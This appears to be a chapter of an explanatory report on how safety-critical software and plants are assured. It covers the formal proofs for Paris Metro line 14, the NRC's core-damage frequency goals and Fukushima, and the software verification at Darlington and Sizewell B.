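European railways use three standards derived from IEC 61508. EN 50126 covers the overall process, EN 50128 covers software and EN 50129 covers hardware. The best-known railway proof, for Line 14 of the Paris Metro, is older than the finished versions of these standards. The line opened in October 1998, the year IEC 61508 first appeared, with trains that could run without drivers.

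The operator, RATP, had already learned from an earlier system, SACEM, which controlled trains on a busy suburban line. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, explains that SACEM's specification was ambiguous and that nobody could be sure the tests were sufficient. Engineers rewrote the specification formally and tried to prove the program correct. They found about 20 errors in the design and code, and the system entered service a year late.

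For line 14, developers used formal methods from the start. They chose the B method, in which a programmer writes an abstract mathematical description and refines it into code step by step. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, statements that must be true for the step to be correct.

For example, an abstract description might specify that a train may enter any free section of track, and that no section ever holds two trains. One obligation is to show that letting a train into a free section never puts two trains in the same section. A refinement might then search a list of sections and pick the first one marked as free. The programmer must prove that the section it picks really is free.

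The safety software for line 14 was written in 115,000 lines of B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada code. The developers proved all 27,800 proof obligations, about one for every three lines of Ada, and most of the proofs were automatic. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014) reports that skilled engineers had to guide 3.3% to 8.1% of the proofs on projects of this kind, or 1,400 to 2,200 of them. The upper figures are consistent with line 14, since 8.1% of 27,800 is about 2,250.

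#### What testing found, and what proof cost

After the proofs, functional testing found no bugs in this software. At the rate Ladkin cites, one to three errors per thousand lines, a program of this size would have contained roughly 90 to 260 errors. The difference is large, although the comparison is approximate and the report of no bugs comes from specialists in the B method.

Proof replaced unit testing. Engineers still tested how the proved software worked with the rest of the system, and then tested the system as a whole. Pelhate, who ran RATP's safety software workshop, said this approach cost about the same as conventional development and gave better quality and safety.

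*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports the effort spent on the train control software for New York's Canarsie line, a later and larger system than line 14's. Writing the formal requirements, which state exactly what the software should do, took 28 person-months, about half the total. Refining them into code, completing the proofs by hand and functional testing took nine person-months each.

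#### What the proofs left out

The B method applied only to code that runs in sequence without interruption. It did not cover timing or the basic software underneath the control program.

The proofs can also depend on facts about the railway. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) describes an example, the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, whose software Siemens had also proved with B. The proofs assumed certain properties of the track layout, which engineers had to check separately against data for the actual network. The usual proof tool ran out of memory on about 80 of these properties, so the researchers used a different one.

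A proof also assumes that the computer executes the program correctly. An electrical disturbance could change a number in memory and send a train into an occupied section even if the program has no errors. Line 14 guards against this with a coded processor, which stores each number in a form that reveals most corruption.

In a simplified version, the computer multiplies each value by 97 and adds a signature assigned to that variable. A value of 5 with signature 12 becomes 97 × 5 + 12 = 497, and a value of 8 with signature 30 becomes 806. Their sum is 1,303, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. This remainder is the sum of the two signatures, so engineers know what it should be before the program runs. If a fault changes 1,303 to 1,311, the remainder becomes 50. A separate checking device detects the difference and stops the train.

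About one in 97 random corruptions would escape this check. Real systems use a much larger multiplier, so the chance is extremely small. Engineers can calculate this chance without knowing how often the processor's parts fail. But the check cannot detect a programming mistake, because the computer would execute the wrong instruction correctly. The proofs deal with those mistakes but don't give a failure rate for the software.

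Operating the line could not establish that rate either. Its original 19 trains, running 18 hours a day, would have to run for about 2,400 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the software met even the upper limit for SIL 4.

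## Nuclear plants and core-damage frequency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a target for a whole nuclear plant, unlike IEC 61508, which sets a failure rate for each safety function. Under the NRC's target, an accident that badly damages the reactor's fuel should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. This core-damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year has guided American reactor regulation since 1990, although a plant can keep its licence without meeting it.

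### How the NRC came to set a goal

Early American regulators picked certain serious accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and required plants to withstand them under pessimistic assumptions, without calculating how likely an accident was. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the overall safety of a light-water reactor, the usual American type, until the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975.

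That study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, examined two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites, and critics found this comparison misleading. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's methods but found that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979.

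Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, so the accident revived interest in its methods. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly.

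The first detailed proposal came in 1980 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that advises the NRC. The committee proposed a goal of 10^-4 large fuel melts per reactor-year. It doubted that anyone could show a much lower rate with high confidence, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures complicate the calculation. It therefore also wanted a limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release.

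The committee also gave large accidents more weight than small ones by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 100 people would count as about 250 deaths. For cancer deaths, it compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution it estimated would kill 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed a limit of 10 cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

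The Commission's final policy statement, in 1986, used a simpler comparison. For people living near a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The goals do not cover environmental damage, harm to workers or sabotage.

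### From health risks to 10^-4 and 10^-5

About five Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 die of cancer. The two objectives therefore allow an annual risk of

0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7 for early death, and

0.001 × 2 × 10^-3 = 2 × 10^-6 for fatal cancer.

In a community of 100,000 people near a plant, about 200 die of cancer each year. The cancer objective would allow an average of 0.2 extra deaths a year, or one every five years.

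To compare a plant with these limits directly, engineers have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that depend mainly on the plant, the core-damage frequency and the frequency of a large early release. A release is early if it happens before people nearby have had time to leave.

The derivation starts from the worst results in the NRC's accident studies. In those, a large early release gives the average person within a mile of the plant about a 3% chance of early death. At 10^-5 such releases per reactor-year, the risk is

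10^-5 × 0.03 = 3 × 10^-7,

which is just inside the limit of 5 × 10^-7. For cancer, the pessimistic assumption is that every core-damage accident also breaches the containment, which gives the average person within ten miles about a 0.4% chance of a fatal cancer. At 10^-4 core-damage accidents per reactor-year, the risk is

10^-4 × 0.004 = 4 × 10^-7,

or a fifth of the limit. A plant could damage its core several times as often as the goal allows and still meet the cancer objective.

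The choice of area also affects the result. A draft of the policy averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version uses 10 miles. The wider circle would have made plants look safer, because it includes many people who would receive very little radiation.

### A small event tree

Engineers calculate a plant's core-damage frequency by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and use an event tree to trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. They estimate each system's probability of failure with fault trees.

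Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years. Diesel generators should then start and power the cooling pumps, but they fail one time in 100. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core until power returns. It also fails one time in 100.

| What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesels start | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Core safe |
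| Diesels fail, steam pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Core safe |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The core-damage frequency from this tree is 10^-5 per year, a tenth of the goal. A real assessment adds up the results of many trees, covering leaks, fires, floods and earthquakes as well as power cuts.

Now suppose that one time in 1,000, a maintenance mistake has disabled both systems. The frequency becomes approximately

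0.1 × (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01) = 1.1 × 10^-4 per year.

This tree alone now exceeds the goal for the entire plant, and the shared mistake accounts for about nine-tenths of the result. A mistake of this kind happened at Three Mile Island, where someone had left two valves closed. The closed valves blocked water from all the emergency pumps to the steam generators, and operators took eight minutes to notice.

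Analysts can estimate some shared failures from operating records, because many plants use similar pumps and diesel generators. They have much less data on rare natural disasters and on faults in the software that now controls some safety systems.

### What the goals decide

To license a plant, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. The law does not define that phrase numerically. The staff judge it from the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance, and from its compliance with the regulations. In 1990 the Commission told the staff to use the safety goals in a general way and not to base specific licensing decisions on them. A plant with an estimated core-damage frequency of 2 × 10^-4 would therefore miss the goal without breaking a rule. For AI regulation, the goals are a precedent for a non-binding target.

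The safety goals do affect which new rules the NRC imposes on existing plants. If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must require it. It can require further improvements only if they would make the plant substantially safer and the benefit justifies the cost. The goals help the staff decide when a plant is safe enough that they should stop seeking improvements.

The numbers affect operators most directly when they want to change something, such as testing a pump less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, sets out how much added risk the NRC will normally consider.

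| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | NRC's usual position |
|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 | Will consider the change, unless the plant's total appears to be well above 10^-4 |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Will consider the change if the plant's total is below 10^-4 |
| Above 10^-5 | Will not normally consider the change |

Each limit for large early releases is ten times lower. Suppose a plant with a core-damage frequency of 5 × 10^-5 proposes a change that would add 3 × 10^-6. Its total would be 5.3 × 10^-5, so the NRC could consider the request. The operator would still have to follow the regulations, preserve safety margins and backup protection, and monitor the effects. It would also have to track its earlier changes, because ten increases of that size would bring the total to 8 × 10^-5.

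#### Why 10^-4 remained a secondary goal

In 1996 the advisory committee recommended giving the core-damage figure the same status as the health objectives. The NRC's executive director, Travers, advised the Commission against this in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000). For most plants, the figure could be stricter than the health objectives, as the calculation above suggests for cancer, so giving it equal status could have tightened the policy without anyone deciding that plants needed to be safer.

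Travers recommended promoting only the qualitative aim, that a severe core-damage accident will not occur at an American plant, and keeping 10^-4 as a useful benchmark. The same paper proposed dropping a 1986 guideline that large releases should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1993, the staff had stopped trying to define a "large release" after concluding that any definition would make the guideline stricter than the health objectives.

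At a public workshop the NRC held on these ideas, industry representatives objected that a fundamental core-damage goal would be a new and much more conservative standard. A representative of the consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that the risk assessments were valid. The following January, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) gave the Commission a rewritten policy. In 2026 the NRC was still citing the 1986 statement, and the core-damage figure was still a stand-in for the health objectives.

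### What defence in depth adds

A designer could meet the release goal of 10^-5 with a reactor that damaged its core once in 100,000 years and had no containment building. The NRC would not accept this design, because it also requires defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. Under the legal definition, reproduced by the database Lexaris, a plant may not rely exclusively on any one layer, "no matter how robust".

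Like the FAA's ban on single failures, this requirement protects the public if the calculation is wrong and nobody notices. Suppose engineers estimate a core-damage frequency of 10^-5 per year and the true value is 10^-3. Without a containment, large releases would also occur at 10^-3 per year. A containment that holds nine times out of ten would reduce this to 10^-4.

Travers distinguished three sources of such errors: poor data, a model that misrepresents how the plant behaves, and omissions by the analysts. Engineers can express the uncertainty from poor data as a range around the result. Omissions are much harder to quantify, because analysts can't calculate the probability of an accident they haven't thought of. An NRC study of future licensing rules describes defence in depth as the way to allow for these uncertainties.

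A shared cause can still defeat two layers at once. For example, a containment that needs electricity for its cooling may fail in the same power cut that damages the core.

### Checking the estimates against history

At 10^-4 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core-damage accident per century on average. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about two accidents would be expected if every plant had exactly met the goal.

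The actual number depends on which reactors are counted. Every list includes Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Fukushima damaged three reactors, so the total is at least five. Some critics also include early or experimental power reactors in which part of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and two French reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980.

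| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1.5 × 10^-4 |
| Reactors damaged in them | 5 | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| The same, plus the four older reactors | 9 | 4.5 × 10^-4 |

All three rates are above 10^-4, but the evidence against that figure is weak. If accidents happened independently at 10^-4 per reactor-year, there would be about a 32% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years.

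Critics have a stronger case against the lower figures that many plants calculate for themselves. If the true average had been 2 × 10^-5, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.4, and the chance of three or more would have been under 1%. If the critics are right, risk assessments leave out a large part of the danger.

Defenders of the estimates reply that the average mixes very different reactor designs. Chernobyl's reactor could become unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment, so its explosion is weak evidence about American plants. Operators have also changed their plants after each accident. They improved training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and after Fukushima they bought portable pumps and generators to use if the installed equipment fails.

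Both points are reasonable, and they make a historical average a poor estimate for any particular plant today. But if the accidents no longer count because the plants have changed, many of the safe years before those changes should not count either. American plants have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. By the formula for failure-free tests, that supports a rate below about 7 × 10^-4 per reactor-year with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 10^-4 at the same confidence would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than all the world's reactors have run so far.

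The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Operators' decisions were central at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and so was a dangerous reactor design at Chernobyl. None of the three accidents happened simply because several independent parts failed together by chance, which is the kind of accident whose probability engineers can calculate best.

### Fukushima and the size of the wave

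The main error at Fukushima was underestimating the tsunami hazard. The owner, TEPCO, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The wave on 11 March 2011 reached roughly 14 metres and flooded buildings that stood 10 metres above the sea.

In the event tree above, the power cut and the failures of the two backups were independent events. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the grid connection, and then the tsunami flooded the diesel generators and electrical panels. The chance that the backups would fail was therefore close to 1 rather than 1 in 10,000, and the frequency of core damage was almost the same as that of such a flood.

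Sand deposits show that very large tsunamis struck the coast north of the plant about once in a thousand years, most recently in 869. A flood that destroys the core at that rate adds 10^-3 per year to the core-damage frequency, ten times the American goal. If an analyst leaves the flood out or estimates it at once in a million years, the total may look excellent. More reliable diesel generators would then improve the calculated total without reducing the risk from flooding.

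In 2008, TEPCO engineers used a government earthquake model to calculate that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site. Managers asked for further study and postponed building defences. A better method of adding up probabilities would not have helped, because the company already had the relevant estimate.

One backup diesel generator at Unit 6 used air cooling instead of seawater, and the flood did not disable it. It supplied power to Units 5 and 6, which helped both avoid core damage.

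The accident also caused harm that the American goals barely measure. Nobody died of acute radiation exposure, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and some areas remained closed for years. The health objectives count only early deaths and cancers. In 2000, Travers had considered a goal for land contamination but recommended against it, partly because the available models predicted contamination poorly.

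### Part 53 and the other reforms of 2026

The 10^-4 figure suits reactors with solid fuel and water cooling. In a molten-salt reactor the fuel may already be liquid, so "core damage" has no obvious meaning. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. These rules became Part 53 of the NRC's regulations.

The staff first tried to make the 1986 health objectives binding. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reports that the staff's drafts would have required applicants, for the first time, to show that a plant met the objectives, which in practice meant a detailed probabilistic risk assessment. The Commission rejected that requirement in March 2024. Commissioner David Wright proposed letting applicants choose their own measures of risk, and the final rule allows this.

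Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Its section *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, in the eCFR, requires applicants to use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable and that "provide an appropriate level of safety", but sets no numerical target. Applicants may also use other systematic methods instead of, or together with, a probabilistic risk assessment, according to the eCFR.

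People who wanted very different rules complained about this flexibility. One commenter asked for a specific number. Another argued that the requirement was too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. A third thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent a measure of risk and get it approved within a single application, and predicted that applicants would fall back on the health objectives.

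In its replies, the NRC (2026) said that applicants may, but need not, use the health objectives, or core-damage and release frequencies where those make sense, and it promised further guidance. It also repeated that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'" Even after 40 years of experience with numerical goals, and with new rules built around risk, the NRC declined to make one number the test for a licence.

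A larger reform would also give estimated frequencies more influence. In mid-2026, under an executive order to speed up licensing, the NRC published a 553-page proposal (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains that engineers would sort possible accidents by how often the initiating event occurs. They would analyze rarer events less conservatively and could drop some as not credible. Operators could also use calculated risks to show that a change to the plant is too minor to need prior approval.

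Sorting events this way could free engineers to work on the accidents that matter most. But it relies on the estimates that are hardest to check. If a flood's frequency is wrongly estimated as once in ten million years, the flood might receive little further analysis, whereas the older approach could require a plant to withstand it regardless of its estimated frequency. The proposal keeps existing rules for certain rare events, including a total loss of alternating-current power.

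The NRC has made other changes to speed up reviews. Since October, a final rule has let applicants use test data from military and Energy Department reactors if they identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). In November, the NRC announced that it would focus the advisory committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee will therefore spend less time on familiar designs, which saves effort but also removes an independent check on whether such a design suits a particular site.

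### Japan's debate

Japanese regulators had drafted numerical goals before Fukushima but had not formally adopted them. In 2013 the country's new Nuclear Regulation Authority agreed to work from the earlier figures, which were 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage and 10^-5 for containment failure. It added a goal that no more than one accident in a million reactor-years should release over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, the main cause of long-term land contamination. The Fukushima accident released roughly a hundred times that amount.

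The caesium goal addresses a harm that the American health objectives largely leave out. Like the American goals, the Japanese figures are aims for the regulator, not a test that a plant must pass to restart. Supporters of a stronger role for the figures argue that they would make the remaining risk explicit and discourage the belief that a plant which meets the rules is perfectly safe. Sceptics doubt that anyone can estimate the frequency of extreme earthquakes and tsunamis well enough. Specialists also disagree about whether the goals should cover evacuation and the loss of communities, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

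## Software that shuts reactors down

When pressure, temperature or power in a reactor leaves its safe range, a protection system stops the chain reaction, usually by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Early protection systems used relays and simple circuits. When computers replaced these in the 1980s and 1990s, regulators in Canada and Britain wanted mathematical analysis of the software and also had limits on how often the whole system could fail.

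### Why the risk model needs a number

An estimate of core-damage frequency has to include the possibility that the reactor fails to shut down. If software triggers the shutdown, the fault tree also needs a probability that the software fails. Leaving it out means assuming that the software never fails.

If a fault that requires a shutdown occurs once a year, and every failed shutdown damages the core, the protection system can fail at most once in 10,000 demands to meet the American goal of 10^-4 core damage events per reactor-year. Any other cause of core damage at the plant would make that limit stricter. Some regulators set a limit for the shutdown function directly. A report by STUK, the Finnish regulator, quotes a national requirement that shutdown must fail less than once in 100,000 demands, "with a good confidence".

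### Darlington

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. They were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software, according to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011). One system had about 7,000 lines of Fortran, the other had 13,000 lines of Pascal, and they had another 6,000 lines of low-level code between them.

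#### How the regulator came to require a proof

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with both sides. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the station's operator, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to computers. It later found in audits that programmers had started coding before the specification was issued, and that the documents were inconsistent with each other. By 1987 it was warning that the software could delay the licence.

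The regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who concluded that nobody could tell from the documents whether the code was correct. He recommended restructuring the software. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the existing code had a good record and that a rewrite could introduce new mistakes. The regulator then asked specialists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, who all advised that there might be a serious problem.

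Ontario Hydro brought in Nancy Leveson, whose recommendations led to a fault-tree analysis of the code. The analysis found no error that could create a hazard, though it prompted 42 changes. Kelly, one of the engineers involved, recalls in *Parnas Tables* that the regulator still found this inadequate.

By January 1989 the two sides were at an impasse. Parnas proposed that Ontario Hydro keep its code but check it mathematically against a precise specification. The regulator agreed that if the check succeeded, the software would no longer block a licence.

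#### Comparing two sets of tables

One team rewrote the requirements as tables. A simplified example for a pressure signal might look like this:

| Pressure reading | Signal to shut down |
|---|---|
| 10.5 or more | On |
| Between 10.3 and 10.5 | Same as before |
| 10.3 or less | Off |

The gap between 10.3 and 10.5 stops the signal from flickering when the pressure hovers near the limit. A table makes it easy to check that the rows cover every possible reading and never overlap, which is hard to do with a paragraph of English.

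A second team worked backwards from the code. For each routine, it wrote a table showing how the outputs depended on the inputs, without the intermediate steps. A third team compared the two sets of tables. If the programmer had written "more than 10.5" where the requirement was "10.5 or more", the tables would differ for a reading of exactly 10.5. Ontario Hydro's safety staff then decided whether the difference affected safety, and changed the code only if it did.

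The teams did almost all of this by hand, using ordinary spreadsheets to draw the tables. Kelly describes one routine with 34 lines of executable code that needed about 21 pages. The regulator's consultant, Richard Taylor, independently redid many of the proofs and questioned Ontario Hydro when the results differed. By today's standards, this was closer to a very careful mathematical inspection than to a machine-checked proof.

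#### What it found and what it cost

Parnas reported that the review uncovered a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The engineers saw less value in the work. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements, thought that writing them formally was worthwhile, but that the proofs added little except to convince the regulator. Kelly thought the exercise had not increased safety at all. Craigen and colleagues recorded safety-related discrepancies in an earlier version of the software and none in the final one, which supports Parnas's view over the engineers'.

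The verification took about 35 person-years. Craigen and colleagues put its cost at C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly gives C$18 million in one place and more than C$30 million in another. The lower of Kelly's figures appears to be based on 60 people working 60-hour weeks for a year, which is well above the survey's estimate of the effort.

The delay probably cost more than either figure. Each month without a licence cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, and the software held up the licence by at least two or three months, which comes to C$40 million to C$60 million. The computer system was supposed to save C$1 million. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the station, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

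Kelly lists the compiler, the program's timing and the small operating system it ran on among the issues the formal process ignored. A match between two sets of tables also can't show that a shutdown system met its requirement to be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. Ontario Hydro added random testing on Parnas's recommendation, but Parnas remained dissatisfied with how it was done.

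#### The licence and the rewrite

The regulator allowed the first reactor to run at 1% of full power in November 1989 and at full power in February 1990. In its letter, it called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. The regulator was concerned about maintenance, because the safety of even a one-line change would be hard to judge without repeating the whole verification. The initial licence therefore allowed no changes.

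Ontario Hydro therefore paid to verify software that it then had to replace. For the replacement, in the 1990s, it instead made formal techniques part of development from the beginning, as Lawford and Wassyng describe in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*. Engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables so they could check the software in two smaller steps, first the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. Special tools turned the tables into theorems for the theorem prover PVS.

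The new design also confined each likely change to one part of the program. Engineers specified constants as ranges, so someone could later adjust a pressure limit within its range without a new proof.

The regulator also changed its own method. After development had finished, it picked one slice of the software and followed it through the documents with the developers. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this approach because developers can't predict which slice the regulator will choose. They add that it works only if the regulator already has confidence in the people and the process.

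### Sizewell B

Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a computerised primary protection system designed to respond to every fault the designers considered. A secondary system without computers covers only the more frequent faults, according to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. The nuclear inspectorate refused to let the operator, Nuclear Electric, run the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case, ministers explained in Hansard's *Sizewell B*.

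#### Checking the code and the chips

Nuclear Electric's original target for the primary system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Part of the evidence came from mathematical analysis of the finished code. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work. Static analysis examines a program without running it. The tool, MALPAS, translates the code into a simpler mathematical language and works out what each routine does to its inputs. Analysts can then compare the result with the specification, much as the teams at Darlington compared tables, but with far more help from the computer.

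Nuclear Electric also checked the compiler's output. Two of its engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, developed a way to show that the machine code in the reactor's memory chips was equivalent to the source code the analysts had studied. This dealt with one of the gaps Kelly identified at Darlington. Because the comparison covered the actual program in the plant, Nuclear Electric did not have to trust or qualify the compiler.

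#### How many tests 10^-4 requires

None of this analysis gave a failure probability, so Nuclear Electric turned to statistical testing. Engineers simulate thousands of randomly chosen emergencies and check that the system responds correctly each time. The formula for failure-free tests works for demands as well as hours. For 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, the number of tests it must pass in a row is

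N = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − 10^-4) ≈ 46,050.

Showing that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands would take only about 4,600 tests. At five minutes per simulated emergency, those tests would take about 16 days, and the larger set of about 46,000 would take about 160 days.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the final version of the Sizewell software faced 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 10^-3 with 99% confidence. They also explain why such tests suit a protection system better than most software. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. The right response to each simulated emergency is to shut down, so it is easy to tell whether the software passed.

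The tests must also resemble real emergencies, which is the harder condition to meet. Engineers have to list the events that could require a shutdown, estimate how often each happens, and simulate how pressure, temperature and coolant flow would change. If they leave out a type of pipe break, even a million successful tests provide no evidence about it. Running one test 46,000 times would provide no more evidence than running it once, since software produces the same output from the same sequence of inputs.

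At Sizewell B, the testers could test only one component of the system. Bishop and Povyakalo later worked out what reliability claims such tests can support without assuming that components fail independently. Suppose three computers run different programs and the system fails if any two of them fail. In the worst case, two programs share a fault that makes both fail on exactly the same inputs. Tests of either program could expose that fault, so 23,000 failure-free tests of each count as 46,000 for the pair. These tests therefore support a claimed failure probability of 10^-4 per demand for the system, the same as 46,000 failure-free tests of the whole system would.

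#### Why 10^-3 was enough

The claim for the primary system ended up at 10^-3, ten times weaker than the original target. Nuclear Electric could accept this because of the secondary system. Suppose a common fault occurs once a year and each system fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million years:

1 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6 per year.

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years has only the primary system to deal with it, but the result is even lower:

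10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7 per year.

It is easier to defend the assumption that the two systems fail independently here than for two computer programs. The secondary system has no software, so a coding error can't disable both. A mistake about how the reactor behaves could still disable both if the designers of each system relied on it.

Sizewell B is the better precedent for combining the two kinds of evidence. The analysis covered inputs that the tests might never reach, and the tests covered the compiled program running on real equipment. Even so, relying on a weaker figure made the target achievable, and doing so depended on having a second, simpler way to stop the reactor.

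### The British two-part test

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's present regulator, asks for two separate arguments about software of this kind. Its inspectors follow ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for review in December 2026.

For the first argument, "production excellence", the operator must show that the supplier followed current standards for safety software, had a good quality management system, and tested every function. People who did not design the system must check it before installation and devise the demonstration that it works with the plant.

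The second is "independent confidence-building". A team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different tools and methods, and reviews the supplier's tests. Static analysis and statistical testing are usually part of this work. Kuball (2024), in slides for the operator EDF Energy, presents statistical testing as a way for the operator to build confidence in the particular application.

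Extra strength in one argument can reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both have to be sound. If the supplier's process had a weakness, the operator must do additional work to compensate for it, and can't also count that work as independent confirmation. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

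ONR also limits the reliability an operator can claim for a computer-based system. Without a robust justification, the operator can claim only that the system works about seven times out of ten. With the best current methods, it can justifiably claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system, the same limit as in the British draft guidelines of 1991. Where a vital function needs several different systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

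Operators may not avoid the ceiling by combining weak systems. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), agreed by bodies from nine countries including Britain and Canada, rules out using four systems that each fail one time in ten to claim a failure probability of 10^-4. It also states that its positions apply to machine learning in nuclear plants, so a learned component in a safety system would face the same demands.

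ONR highly recommends statistical testing but wants the case for software to rest mainly on engineering evidence. British operators have kept using statistical testing since Sizewell B. At the Dungeness B station, for example, engineers tested a replacement data-processing and control system to support a claim of one failure in 100 demands. Testing for Hinkley Point C was under way in 2020.

### The American approach

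The NRC, by contrast, has since 1993 told applicants to assume that an error in digital equipment disables all the redundant channels at once, and to show that the plant can withstand the failure. The policy, explained in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), covers every event in the plant's accident analysis. If the shared failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a different way to perform that function, or another function that protects the plant, and show that the same error is unlikely to affect this backup. The backup might be a separate electronic circuit, or an operator using a switch if there is enough time. The control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions.

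This removes the need to decide how reliable the software is. An applicant with a flawless proof has to make the same assumption as one with mediocre tests. But both may have to buy and maintain a backup, even where it would hardly reduce the risk.

Dorman, then the NRC's executive director, proposed more flexibility in August 2022 in the paper SECY-22-0076. The Commission approved an expanded policy in May 2023. Applicants can now use a risk calculation to show that a shared failure matters too little to need a separate backup, or justify some other protective measure. The manual controls are still required, though applicants can ask for an exemption.

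The calculation still doesn't require a failure rate for the software. Suppose a plant needs a certain digital function once in 10,000 years, and without it the remaining equipment and operators fail to protect the core one time in 200. Even if the software failed every time, it would add

10^-4 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-7 per year

to the core-damage frequency. That is below the 10^-6 under which the NRC will normally consider a change, so the applicant has a good argument against adding a backup.

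The staff will not accept, for the systems most important to safety, an argument that good design techniques have made the shared failure less likely. Dorman explained that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of such failures reliably. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, later complained that the guidance pushes applicants towards assuming that the failure is certain, or close to it, which could skew the results. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff disagreed and repeated that experience was insufficient.

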